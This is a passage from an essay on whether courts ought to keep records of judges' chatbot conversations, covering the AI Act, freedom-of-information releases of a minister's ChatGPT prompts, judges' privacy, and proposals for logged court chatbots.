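With a 10% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. A judge who learns from each answer how to phrase the next question will probably need fewer attempts. The evidence is in the discarded answers, as it is in the discarded results when a court president repeats a random draw, so a useful record has to include every conversation about the case.

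The AI Act might not require courts to keep a record of AI advice. Whether a court tool is high-risk depends on its intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't specifically intended for judges. Courts also only have to keep logs they control. If a judge uses a personal account, the court will have no record of the conversation, though the chatbot company may.

Public-records laws have made some officials' AI chats public. In March 2025, the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had held as a minister, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The release showed that a minister's prompts can be public records. But Kyle was asking for background and publicity advice, not a recommendation about a person's case,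 so the chats don't show whether publication would expose an improper override.

Freedom of information laws also have large gaps. They give access only to what a public body holds, so they are little help if an official has already deleted the chat. They also often exclude judges. The UK's law doesn't cover the courts' judicial work, and the US federal law excludes the federal courts, so a reporter can request a minister's prompts but not the ones a judge used in deciding a case.

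Courts have decent reasons to protect judges' prompts. The Victorian Law Reform Commission heard that judges in the state worry that disclosing their AI searches could harm their privacy and reputation. A careful judge might ask a chatbot for the best argument for prison and then for the best argument against it. A newspaper that printed only the first question could make that judge look biased. If courts stored complete conversations under seal, an appeal court or a corruption investigator could read them without making them public.

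Such logs could reveal more than any form described so far. An official who fills in an override form knows it is for reviewers, but people often type to a chatbot as if nobody else will read it. A judge who wants to jail a man because he is an immigrant might ask the chatbot for a lawful reason that doesn't mention immigration. The judge would then put that reason on the form, but the chat would still contain the real one. Someone who had taken a bribe would presumably be more careful, and might use a private phone or no chatbot at all.

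Courts could reduce this problem by giving judges an approved chatbot that logs everything and forbidding any other for casework. An investigator would then not have to prove a corrupt motive to discipline a judge for using an unlogged chatbot. But many courts have been slow to set rules. In a 2023 UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems, cited by Satterthwaite, 44% had used AI for their work, and only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines.

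New South Wales, also in Australia, has gone further and banned judges from using generative AI to write the reasons for their decisions or analyze evidence. The ban prevents judges from using a chatbot's answer to avoid responsibility for a decision, but it also gives a judge who consults one anyway a good reason to delete the conversation.
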